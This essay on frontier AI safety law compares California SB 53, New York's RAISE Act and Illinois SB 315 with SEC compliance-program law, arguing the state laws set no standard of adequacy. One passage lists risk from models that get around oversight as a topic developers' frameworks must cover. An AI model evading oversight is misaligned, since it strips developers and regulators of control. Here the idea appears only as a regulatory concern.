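# What a "reasonably designed" safety standard would require of frontier AI developers

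## Reasonableness duties and the gap in frontier AI law

A reasonableness duty is a legal duty to take suitable care when the law does not specify in advance what that care involves. Such duties are old and common. Negligence law, which lets injured people sue those who carelessly harmed them, requires the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. European data protection law requires "appropriate" security for personal data. US securities rules require investment firms to keep compliance procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent violations. These procedures must fit the firm's actual risks and be likely to prevent violations, but they need not be infallible.

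California, New York and Illinois now have safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws concern catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits that risk, and must then follow it. None of the three laws requires the framework to be good enough for the risk. Earlier bills in California and New York included such a requirement, using the terms "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York repealed its requirement about three months after the governor signed it. Whether such a duty could work for AI depends a good deal on how well courts and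 regulators have applied the same words elsewhere.

### Three ways to write a safety duty

Suppose a city wants fewer people to fall ill from restaurant chicken. It could pass a fixed rule that restaurants must cook every piece to 165°F at the center. An inspector would then need only a thermometer, and cooks would know exactly what the rule requires. But a chef who kills the bacteria by holding the meat at a lower temperature for much longer would still violate the rule.

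Or the city could set no rules for cooking and impose liability for outcomes, so that the restaurant pays whenever its chicken makes someone ill, however careful the kitchen was. The owner then has a reason to find the most cost-effective precautions. That reason weakens if a bad enough outbreak would bankrupt the restaurant, because no court can collect more than the restaurant has. This is a serious limit for harms as large as those the AI laws address.

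Under a process-based duty, the restaurant must work out where food could become unsafe in its own kitchen, adopt procedures likely to prevent it, follow them, and revise them when the menu changes. An inspector can find a violation before anybody falls ill, and one sick customer does not prove a violation. But somebody has to judge whether the procedures are any good, and a binder of temperature logs is little evidence that the cooks use it.

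Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic account of the choice between precise rules and open standards. Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers fill in a rule before people act, while a court fills in a standard afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, since someone must gather the information in advance. A standard costs more to comply with and to apply, since each company has to predict what a court will think and each court has to work the question out. The better choice depends largely on how often the same conduct recurs. If it recurs thousands of times, it makes sense to settle the question once, but if it is rare or always different, a detailed rule may be wasted effort. On this account, frontier AI looks like a case for standards, because there are few developers and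 their models change every few months. But having few developers also means few lawsuits, and without decided cases a standard stays vague for a long time.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer supplied the account of process duties in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which sorts regulation by the stage of a company's work at which government intervenes. Government can prescribe the technology a company uses, set a performance level for its output, or intervene at the planning stage by requiring the company to analyze and manage its own hazards. Their examples of planning-stage regulation included food safety and chemical plants. They argued that it suits industries in which companies differ too much for one technology to fit all and regulators cannot easily measure the output they care about. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where an agency cannot measure a catastrophe that has not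 happened. Coglianese and Lazer also warned that although a company knows its risks best, its interests are not the public's, so government still needs some way to tell real planning from paperwork.

### Numbers that decide who, and numbers that decide what

Critics and supporters of AI laws often argue about "thresholds" without noticing that the word has two meanings. A conduct threshold is a fixed technical limit on what a developer may do, such as a ban on releasing a model that scores above a certain mark on a test of bioweapons knowledge. A coverage threshold only determines which companies have duties under the law.

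The state laws apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Such a company is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Crossing the compute threshold does not affect how the company must build the model or whether it may release it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the European Union sets its threshold for the strictest duties lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets its AI Office designate smaller models directly. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

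The state laws address conduct thresholds only indirectly. They require the framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the mitigations that follow, so the developer chooses the test, the score and the consequence. There is a decent reason to keep such numbers out of a statute, because a test that separates safe from dangerous models today may no longer do so in a year. This supports leaving the technical detail open, but it does not show that the law should also leave open how much protection the thresholds and mitigations must provide.

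### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its central duty is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. These include thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, and the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

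A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, but a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

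New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the first text and replaces it with one that follows California's closely. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act, with power to make rules.

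Illinois added an audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must each year retain an independent third-party auditor with access to unredacted materials. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider a trial run before the first audit is due, which suggests that practicing lawyers expect the audit to be more than a formality.

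| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
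| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and most of the companies at issue earn far more. Penalties for multiple violations could add up, but the statutes don't specify how to count violations when one bad practice continues for months.

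### Following the framework, and having a good one

Whether a developer complies with its own framework is a separate question from whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate for the risk. All three statutes penalize a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but none has an equivalent clause for inadequate frameworks or safeguards.

Suppose one developer publishes a thin framework with a couple of easy tests and follows it exactly. Another promises extensive outside testing, staged release and strong security, but misses a step under deadline pressure. Only the second has broken the law, even though its models may be much safer, so a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less.

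A court looking for a duty of adequacy in the texts would find the word "adequacy" in one of the ten topics that a developer's framework must describe. That topic is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before the developer deploys a model or uses it widely inside the company. The developer satisfies the requirement by explaining how it reviews adequacy, and it sets its own standard for that review.

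A somewhat better argument starts from the definition. A frontier AI framework means documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a developer that fails to publish a compliant document is liable for a penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that nothing stops a company from publishing, in effect, a statement that it does almost nothing because it thinks the risks unimportant. That probably goes a little too far, because a document with no protocols for mitigation is arguably not a framework. Even on this reading, though, the definition requires only that some protocol exist, however weak.

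The legislative findings of California and New York come closer to a reasonableness duty. Both declare that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care is the language of negligence law, so both legislatures had the wording to impose such a duty. But they put it in the preamble, beside a stated intent to create more transparency, and left it out of the operative sections.

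The ban on misleading statements may have more effect in practice. A developer that assures the public its safeguards are strong, while its own staff have concluded they are not, risks a penalty for the assurance. This penalizes weak safeguards only indirectly, and not when a developer says little or is candid about their weakness.

New York's new office could in principle use its rulemaking power to set a minimum level of protection, but such a rule would invite a challenge that the office had exceeded its authority. The act authorizes rules to implement its provisions, and the further requirements it mentions are for reporting and publication, such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks to the office.

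The Illinois audit seems unlikely to supply the missing check on quality. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, describe material deviations, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This is valuable and ought to catch a framework that the developer has written but does not follow. But the auditor measures the developer against the section, which requires the developer to write its own framework, so a developer that faithfully follows a thin framework should pass.

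The statutory text supports ARI's complaint that California's law and the two modeled on it set no level of sufficiency. Other law could still supply one, because each statute preserves duties and remedies that exist elsewhere. A person harmed by a model could therefore sue for negligence, and a jury would consider whether the developer's precautions were adequate, though normally only after the harm had occurred.

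Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the design on other grounds in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They argue that lawmakers may lock in policies that do not work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose their practices produces evidence for better rules later. They describe SB 53 as trusting developers to design appropriate practices while government verifies what they claim, and they do not regard the law as final. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a weaker one for disclosure alone, because legislators can impose a general duty of reasonable care without knowing which safeguards will work.

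### How "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" fell out

California's legislature had already passed a bill with that general duty. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Senate Bill 1047, before he wrote SB 53. It passed the Assembly 49 to 15 in August 2024, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

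The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) held the developer's written safety protocol to an outside standard of reasonable care. Before training began, the developer needed a protocol whose protections, if carried out, would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

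The drafters also distinguished between whether a developer followed its protocol and whether the protocol was adequate. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. A senior officer also had to sign a yearly statement for the attorney general that included an assessment of the risk that following the protocol might still not be enough. None of the three later laws requires a named executive to assess that risk.

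Supporters argued that the duty was not new. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document in favor of the bill, described reasonable care as "an extremely common legal standard" that developers already owed under ordinary tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. It stressed that companies would remain free to choose their methods. Even if the duty already existed, the bill would have added a way to enforce it before anyone was hurt. A negligence claim requires an injured person, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an order to change or stop a dangerous practice. For most violations, fines would have been available only where there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

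*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch opposition to the bill in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI, and Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi warned of damage to innovation. Other contested provisions would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and operators of large computing clusters to vet their customers. According to experts cited by CSIS, even committed European supporters of AI safety would have thought the whole package too heavy at the time.

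In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to the bill's coverage. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, and did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

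In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom did not directly criticize reasonable care as a legal test. His remark about stringent standards comes closest, but it is an odd objection to a test that adjusts to the circumstances, since reasonable care for a harmless function is very little care. A year later he signed SB 53, which selects models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on companies with over half a billion dollars in revenue. The new law kept the feature he had criticized at most length, selecting models by scale, and concentrated even more on the largest companies, but it dropped the duty of reasonable care, which he had hardly discussed.

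SB 53 became less strict as it moved through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 had required them to have that ability. CSIS found that legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. The last amendments also lowered a maximum penalty that had been $10 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

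In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further than SB 53. The State Senate's text of the bill as introduced required a protocol with "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. The version that passed required developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, according to Baker McKenzie's summary, barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

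Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban on deployment under the heading "Strict Liability". That is not strict liability in the usual legal sense, which attaches to harm regardless of how reasonable anyone was, because the ban depended on whether a risk was unreasonable. But the label is partly apt, since the ban concerned the risk from the model rather than the developer's conduct, which is what a duty of reasonable care governs. A developer could take every known precaution, find that a serious danger remained, and have to withhold the model. Supporters would regard that as the purpose of the clause, but it means that a developer could spend a billion dollars on training, act diligently, and still have no product to sell.

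Hochul's amendments removed both the safeguards duty and the ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes much of the text as replaced with California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents alignment with California as the purpose of the change. Uniformity is a legitimate goal, because a developer releases one model to the whole country, and two different legal tests for the same release would cost money without obviously making anyone safer. ARI had praised the original RAISE Act for the provisions the amendments removed, because they gave the public recourse against a company that failed to protect it. Both points can be right, since the states could have aligned on the stricter standard. CSIS sees a pattern in which the heavier bills failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice became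 law.

### Commitments that a developer can rewrite

A law that enforces a company's own promises becomes weaker when the company weakens those promises. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from mid-2026, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball write that within two years all three top AI companies had retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside rule prevented it. They also assert that no existing law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. This matches the text of the three state laws but is too broad as a claim about all law, because the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate risk, with a Code of Practice to fill in the detail. In Congress, bills such as Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* were competing to set a national standard.

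ARI gives no examples to support its charge of backsliding, and it advocates the stricter law that the charge supports. But one prominent case fits. Since 2023 Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which in its earlier versions committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a rewritten policy without the commitment to pause unilaterally. Its main stated reason was that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The company added that testing had left it unclear whether models had crossed some of its thresholds, that government action had been slow, and that a company could hardly meet the most demanding safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks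 the whole industry should do.

These are serious reasons why one company should not bear the burden of the safeguards alone, but none of them is that the safeguards had become unnecessary. A legal minimum that also bound the company's competitors would address a good part of these concerns, at least for competitors within reach of US law.

SB 53 did not cover the change. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. Whatever the company's motive, the attorney general cannot enforce the more ambitious promises as a framework, because they are in the voluntary document. In the same announcement, Anthropic also welcomed the act because it would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments.

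A developer that materially changes its legal framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and New York and Illinois have the same rule. The statutes set no standard for the justification. If a developer weakened its framework, an attorney general could sue over a late notice, a missing explanation or a false statement about the change, but not over the weakening itself.

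## What securities regulators require of a compliance program

Since 2004, American investment advisers, which manage or recommend investments for other people, have had a duty that the state AI laws leave out, to have procedures good enough for the risk. Rule 206(4)-7 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, requires every adviser registered with the SEC to have written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The same phrase appears in the SEC's rule on brokers' access to exchanges and in the rules on banks' anti-money-laundering programs, but Rule 206(4)-7, usually called the compliance rule, covers more of a firm's business than either.

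The SEC adopted the rule in December 2003, during a scandal over mutual funds. Some fund managers had let favored investors make rapid trades at the expense of the funds' other shareholders, or buy at a day's price after the deadline for that price had passed. *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the SEC release that announced and explained the rule, reported that executives had overruled their own compliance staff for business reasons. Most advisers already had some written policies, so requiring only a manual would have changed little.

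### The parts of the rule

Under the rule, an adviser may not advise clients unless it has adopted and implemented written policies, reviews them at least once a year, and has named a chief compliance officer to administer them.

The SEC did not list what a compliance program must contain, because advisers differ too much in what they do. Each adviser should identify the conflicts of interest and other features of its operations that put clients at risk, and write policies to address them. A small firm with no competing business interests can use simple policies. If a brokerage company buys that firm, the firm gains a reason to send its clients' trades to its new parent, and the SEC would expect it to reassess whether its old policies guard against that. A trade group estimated that an adviser could buy a ready-made compliance manual for under $1,000, but the adviser would still have to adapt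 it to its own business.

The release named ten subjects that the SEC expected policies to cover where relevant, including the accuracy of disclosures, the safekeeping of client assets and the valuation of holdings. The list looks rather like the ten topics of a frontier AI framework, but an adviser's policies on each relevant subject must also be reasonably designed to prevent violations.

Policies should aim to prevent violations, detect those that happen anyway, and correct them promptly. Several commenters called this unrealistic and asked for policies designed only to promote compliance. The SEC kept prevention as a key objective, though it accepted that no set of policies will stop every violation. For detection, it suggested tests for patterns over time, such as comparing the returns of accounts a manager is supposed to run the same way. If one client's account keeps doing better than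 the others, the manager may be giving that client the best trades.

The SEC also dealt with companies that set their own thresholds, as frontier developers do. Under a companion rule for mutual funds, a fund must decide when the market price of a holding has become unreliable, for example because news broke after a foreign exchange closed, and then estimate a fair value. Some funds had written criteria that were seldom met, so they kept using stale prices that fast traders could exploit. The SEC wrote that a fund's later reviews of its pricing should reveal when its criteria were not sensitive enough, and it can fault a fund for the threshold it chose.

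Securities regulators require firms to implement their compliance policies as well as adopt them. Many funds had contracts requiring the intermediaries that took investors' orders to separate early orders from late ones. The SEC said these contracts were not enough by themselves and told funds to obtain assurances that the intermediaries' procedures worked in practice.

The yearly review must assess whether the policies are adequate and whether they have been implemented effectively. It should take account of compliance problems from the past year and changes in the business or the law. A serious incident may call for an earlier review. In 2023 the SEC amended the rule to make advisers document the review in writing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the amendment down in 2024 along with a package of rules for private funds, and the SEC has since removed it from the rulebook.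 An adviser that makes records of its review must still keep them for five years.

An adviser's chief compliance officer must know the Advisers Act and be senior enough to make others follow the firm's policies. A small firm can give the job to an existing employee. The SEC added protections for a mutual fund's compliance officer, because she often works for the management company she oversees. Only the fund's board can remove her, the board approves her pay, and she meets the independent directors without management at least once a year. Compliance officers at advisers have none of these protections, so their jobs and pay depend on executives they may need to contradict.

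### Violations without harm or intent

An adviser that has no procedure for dividing good trades fairly among its clients breaks the rule even if, by luck, nobody has yet favored one client over another. The SEC stated in 2003 that a lack of adequate policies would be a violation "independent of any other securities law violation", and that the point was to act before the failure could hurt anybody. This is probably the rule's most useful feature for addressing catastrophic risk from AI.

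The SEC's compliance rule can also produce silly results. *The SEC's New Compliance Program Rule for Investment Advisers*, an early critique by White, an advisory firm's general counsel, describes a hypothetical adviser that kept certain ledgers for the required five years but had no written procedure requiring this. That adviser would probably have violated the compliance rule while obeying the recordkeeping rule. White thought the SEC highly unlikely to sue over such a technical violation. He worried more that examiners would find it easier to criticize a manual than to detect real misconduct, and that firms would spend heavily to avoid that criticism.

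The SEC has treated negligence as enough for a violation, even though the rule rests on an antifraud provision, section 206(4) of the Advisers Act, which prohibits fraudulent, deceptive or manipulative conduct. In *SEC v. Steadman* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington held that section 206(4) does not require scienter, the legal term for an intent to deceive. The rule's wording supports the same reading, because "reasonably designed" describes the policies, and an adviser can sincerely believe in a bad manual. In response to comments, the SEC changed the final text to call a violation "unlawful" rather than fraudulent, though it said that the substance was the same. White argued that a violation would still carry the fraud label, for example when a prospective client asked whether the firm had ever committed fraud.

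White also doubted that the SEC had the power to adopt the rule. Section 206(4) lets the agency "define, and prescribe means reasonably designed to prevent" fraudulent conduct (quoted in SEC 2007). White objected that the compliance rule defines no fraud and covers much conduct that is not fraudulent, such as poor record-keeping. The natural answer is that the power to prescribe means of prevention must go beyond the power to define fraud. White's argument gained some support when the Fifth Circuit also read section 206(4) narrowly in its 2024 decision, but the 2003 compliance rule remains in force. A legislature could avoid this dispute over AI by putting the duty in the statute instead of leaving an agency to derive it from a more general power.

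### SEC v. Commonwealth Equity Services

The SEC had to defend a compliance-rule claim in court when it sued Commonwealth Equity Services, a Massachusetts adviser that works through about 2,300 largely independent representatives. The case concerned mutual fund share classes, which are versions of the same fund with different fees. Commonwealth's clients bought funds through a platform run by National Financial Services, a Fidelity affiliate. According to appeals judge Lynch's opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC* (2025), fund companies paid the affiliate to offer some share classes, and from 2014 it passed 80 percent of that revenue to Commonwealth. Commonwealth could therefore earn more when a client held a more expensive share class of a fund that also offered a cheaper one. The affiliate paid Commonwealth about $189 million between July 2014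 and December 2018, but that sum included other payments, and the parties disputed how much was revenue sharing.

In its 2014 brochure, Commonwealth told clients that it received part of the fees from funds sold without a transaction charge, and that it "may" receive other payments that presented a potential conflict of interest. The brochure did not disclose that the firm also shared revenue from funds sold with a transaction charge, or that cheaper classes of the same funds existed. In 2019 the SEC sued, alleging that Commonwealth had negligently failed to disclose its conflicts and had failed to adopt and implement policies reasonably designed to identify and disclose them.

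In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC*, the trial judge (Talwani, 2023) granted the SEC summary judgment on both claims in April 2023, deciding them without a trial because she found no important facts in dispute. The policies claim takes up about two pages of her 31-page opinion. Commonwealth argued that the rule did not require a written policy on disclosing conflicts. Talwani rejected this because undisclosed conflicts are a primary concern of the Advisers Act and the rule requires policies that prevent violations of the act. The SEC also argued that Commonwealth had not implemented the policy it did have, which required it to disclose all compensation. On this point, Talwani referred back to her finding that the disclosures were inadequate. She set out a negligence test for the disclosure claim but made no separate finding about state of mind on the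 policies claim.

Her account of the facts includes better evidence about the compliance program than she used in her reasoning. Commonwealth's manual told several departments, including Finance, to notify Compliance before the firm accepted any compensation that its disclosures did not describe. In 2015 Finance built a program to track the shared revenue and calculated what the firm earned on each type of fund, but did not share the analysis with Compliance. In July 2016 the Fidelity affiliate showed Finance that moving clients out of certain funds into cheaper alternatives would cut the clients' costs and Commonwealth's revenue. Finance did not pass that presentation on either. These facts would support a strong argument that the program was inadequate, since the people who knew about the conflict were not telling the people who wrote the disclosures. Commonwealth could have answered that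 its manual was sound and that Finance had neglected it. That would have moved the dispute from the design of the policies to their implementation, which the rule also covers.

The district court ordered Commonwealth to pay roughly $93 million. Most of that was disgorgement, meaning the surrender of profits from wrongdoing, and the rest was interest and a $6.5 million penalty. On April 1, 2025, the First Circuit vacated the judgment and sent the case back, holding that the district court was wrong to treat every potential conflict as material. An omitted fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information. A jury normally decides that question.

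A jury could have found for either side on this evidence. Commonwealth had an estimated 319,000 advisory clients, and the SEC presented testimony from none of them. It had questioned six representatives, most of whom described cost as one factor among several. They could also compare share classes in the funds' public documents. The panel resolved the policies claim in one sentence of a footnote. Because Talwani had relied on much the same reasoning for both claims, the policies claim should have gone to a jury too.

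### Proving that a program is inadequate

The First Circuit did not hold that Commonwealth's policies were adequate, and it offered no test of reasonable design. But its footnote shows that a policies claim can be weak when it depends on another violation. If the missing information was not material, leaving it out was not a disclosure violation, and the manual had not failed to prevent one. To win the policies claim without a disclosure violation, the SEC would have needed to identify the risk Commonwealth should have seen, show what a reasonable firm would have done about it, and explain why Commonwealth's procedures fell short.

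A claim that a compliance program is not reasonably designed is easiest to prove when the firm has no relevant policy at all. Talwani relied on a 2021 Pennsylvania decision against Ambassador Advisors, whose compliance manual contained nothing on the duty to disclose conflicts. The judge in that case thought any reasonable jury would find a violation. Most disputed programs are likely to be mediocre rather than missing. Each side would then bring experts on what a good program looks like, and a jury would have to choose between them unless the answer was so clear that reasonable people could not disagree. The SEC is less able to avoid a jury since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant the agency sues for fraud is entitled to one. A frontier developer sued over a weak safety program could surely afford the experts and the trial.

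No jury heard the Commonwealth case. The firm agreed in March 2026 to pay a $5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's notice of the outcome, *Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC d/b/a Commonwealth Financial Network* (2026). After more than six years of litigation, the SEC had obtained about a twentieth of the original award and no lasting judgment on whether the firm's policies had been reasonably designed.

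### Supervisors and red flags

An older provision, section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, allows the SEC to sanction a brokerage firm for failing reasonably to supervise someone who broke the securities laws, and a related provision extends this to individual supervisors. Unlike the compliance rule, section 15(b)(4)(E) applies only if the supervised person has committed a violation.

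Supervisors have a defense, and the Advisers Act contains a similar one, which the SEC summarized in its 2003 release. The firm must have had procedures reasonably designed to prevent and detect violations, and a system for applying them. The supervisor must have reasonably carried out her duties under those procedures and had no reason to believe that the employee was disregarding them. A supervisor who meets these conditions is not held responsible if an employee breaks the rules anyway. She loses the defense if the firm did not apply its procedures, or if she had reason to suspect a problem and did nothing.

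The leading example is Salomon Brothers, once one of Wall Street's most powerful bond dealers. In 1991 its chairman, John Gutfreund, and two other top executives, Thomas Strauss and John Meriwether, learned that Paul Mozer, who ran its government bond trading, had submitted a false $3.15 billion bid at a Treasury auction. Casebriefs' *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, et al*, a summary for law students, reports that the firm's chief legal officer, Donald Feuerstein, told them this was a criminal act. The three took no action against Mozer for months, and he kept breaking the law. They settled charges of failure to supervise and agreed to penalties.

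The executives' own lawyer had told them of a crime, but the SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss* (1992), which combined the order against them with a report on supervisors' responsibilities, also addressed supervisors who know less. They must respond vigorously even to indications of wrongdoing, now usually called red flags, and they may not simply accept the suspected employee's explanation. The SEC did not charge Feuerstein, who had not been Mozer's direct supervisor, but it warned that a legal or compliance officer who helps decide how to respond to misconduct can share a supervisor's responsibility for making sure the firm acts. The 2003 release added that the title of chief compliance officer does not by itself make someone a supervisor. An officer's responsibility depends on what she does in the firm.

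In a later case the signs were less explicit, but it was enough that an analyst's published work looked wrong. Investment Executive's *SEC settles with former Saloman research executives* concerns two supervisors of Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, a successor firm. The SEC found that in 2000 and 2001 they had "failed to respond adequately to red flags" that his ratings and price targets were unrealistically optimistic.

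Red flags can make it much easier to prove that a company fell short. A claim about poor design depends on expert opinion about what the company should have foreseen, whereas a red-flag claim depends on what the company already knew and what it did next. At Commonwealth, the 2016 presentation to Finance could have served as a red flag. Evidence of a red flag is often a memo, a meeting or a test result, which a judge or jury can understand without first deciding what an ideal compliance program contains. But a red-flag duty does not cover a company that avoids learning about its risks, so it must be paired with a duty to look for problems.

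### Law made by settlement

The Salomon and Grubman cases ended in settlements, as Commonwealth eventually did and as is typical of the field. Critics object that the SEC is making law that no court has tested. In a settlement the agency drafts the findings, the company usually neither admits nor denies them, and lawyers for other companies treat the order as a guide to what the rule requires. InvestmentNews' *Commonwealth Financial Network beats SEC in long-running conflict of interest dispute*, written after the appeal, called Commonwealth's decision to fight "highly unusual" and reported that many executives fear a backlash from the regulator. If companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, the number of settlements is poor evidence that the SEC's reading of the rule is right.

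White anticipated part of this soon after the SEC adopted the rule. He wrote that the agency could bring a charge after finding just one respect in which it thought a program was not reasonably designed. He added that it could tell advisers to have procedures against conduct that might not be illegal, and firms would then have to treat that conduct as a violation. Commonwealth lends the objection some support. The law firm Foley & Lardner suggested in *First Circuit’s Reversal of Summary Judgment Clarifies Materiality Standard for Advisory Conflicts* that the ruling cast doubt on the basis of many earlier settlements over share classes.

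The SEC replies that its settlements apply duties companies already had. Commonwealth argued that the agency had not given it fair notice, because the agency had known about revenue sharing for two decades and had considered rules on disclosing it without adopting any. The SEC answered that advisers had owed a duty to disclose conflicts for more than 50 years, and that the instructions for its disclosure form had explained how to do so for about a decade. Judge Talwani agreed with the SEC, relying on a 1963 Supreme Court decision, but the First Circuit decided the appeal on other grounds.

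The Supreme Court has told advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest, but not what a reasonably designed compliance program contains. The SEC could point to the topics and examples in its 2003 release. It had declined to publish templates because they would be voluminous and each firm would need to rewrite them. That is a fair reason, but it means firms must look to examiners and settlements for the detail. A published settlement is useful evidence of what the SEC will charge, but much weaker evidence of what a court would require, because the company had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the merits.

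An AI regulator would have trouble building even this imperfect kind of law. The SEC had 7,790 registered advisers when it wrote the compliance rule, so it could expect a steady supply of cases. There are so few frontier developers that years might pass without a settlement, and the first one would probably reflect one company's bargaining position as much as any general view of reasonable safety.

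### Enforcement under Paul Atkins

As an SEC commissioner in 2007, Paul Atkins argued that Rule 206(4)-8, which bars advisers from misleading investors in the funds they manage, should require scienter rather than mere negligence. The compliance rule rests on the same section of the Advisers Act, so his argument would seem to apply to it too. Atkins became SEC chairman in April 2025, but that September the agency filed a settled case under Rule 206(4)-8 against the adviser Tomislav Vukota and two of his firms, alleging negligence, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Atkins SEC Continues Negligence-Based Enforcement Under Advisers Act Rule 206(4)-8* (2025). The defendants agreed to pay millions of dollars. The law firm called the continuity surprising, but noted that Atkins might have objected privately and that one case did not settle the policy.

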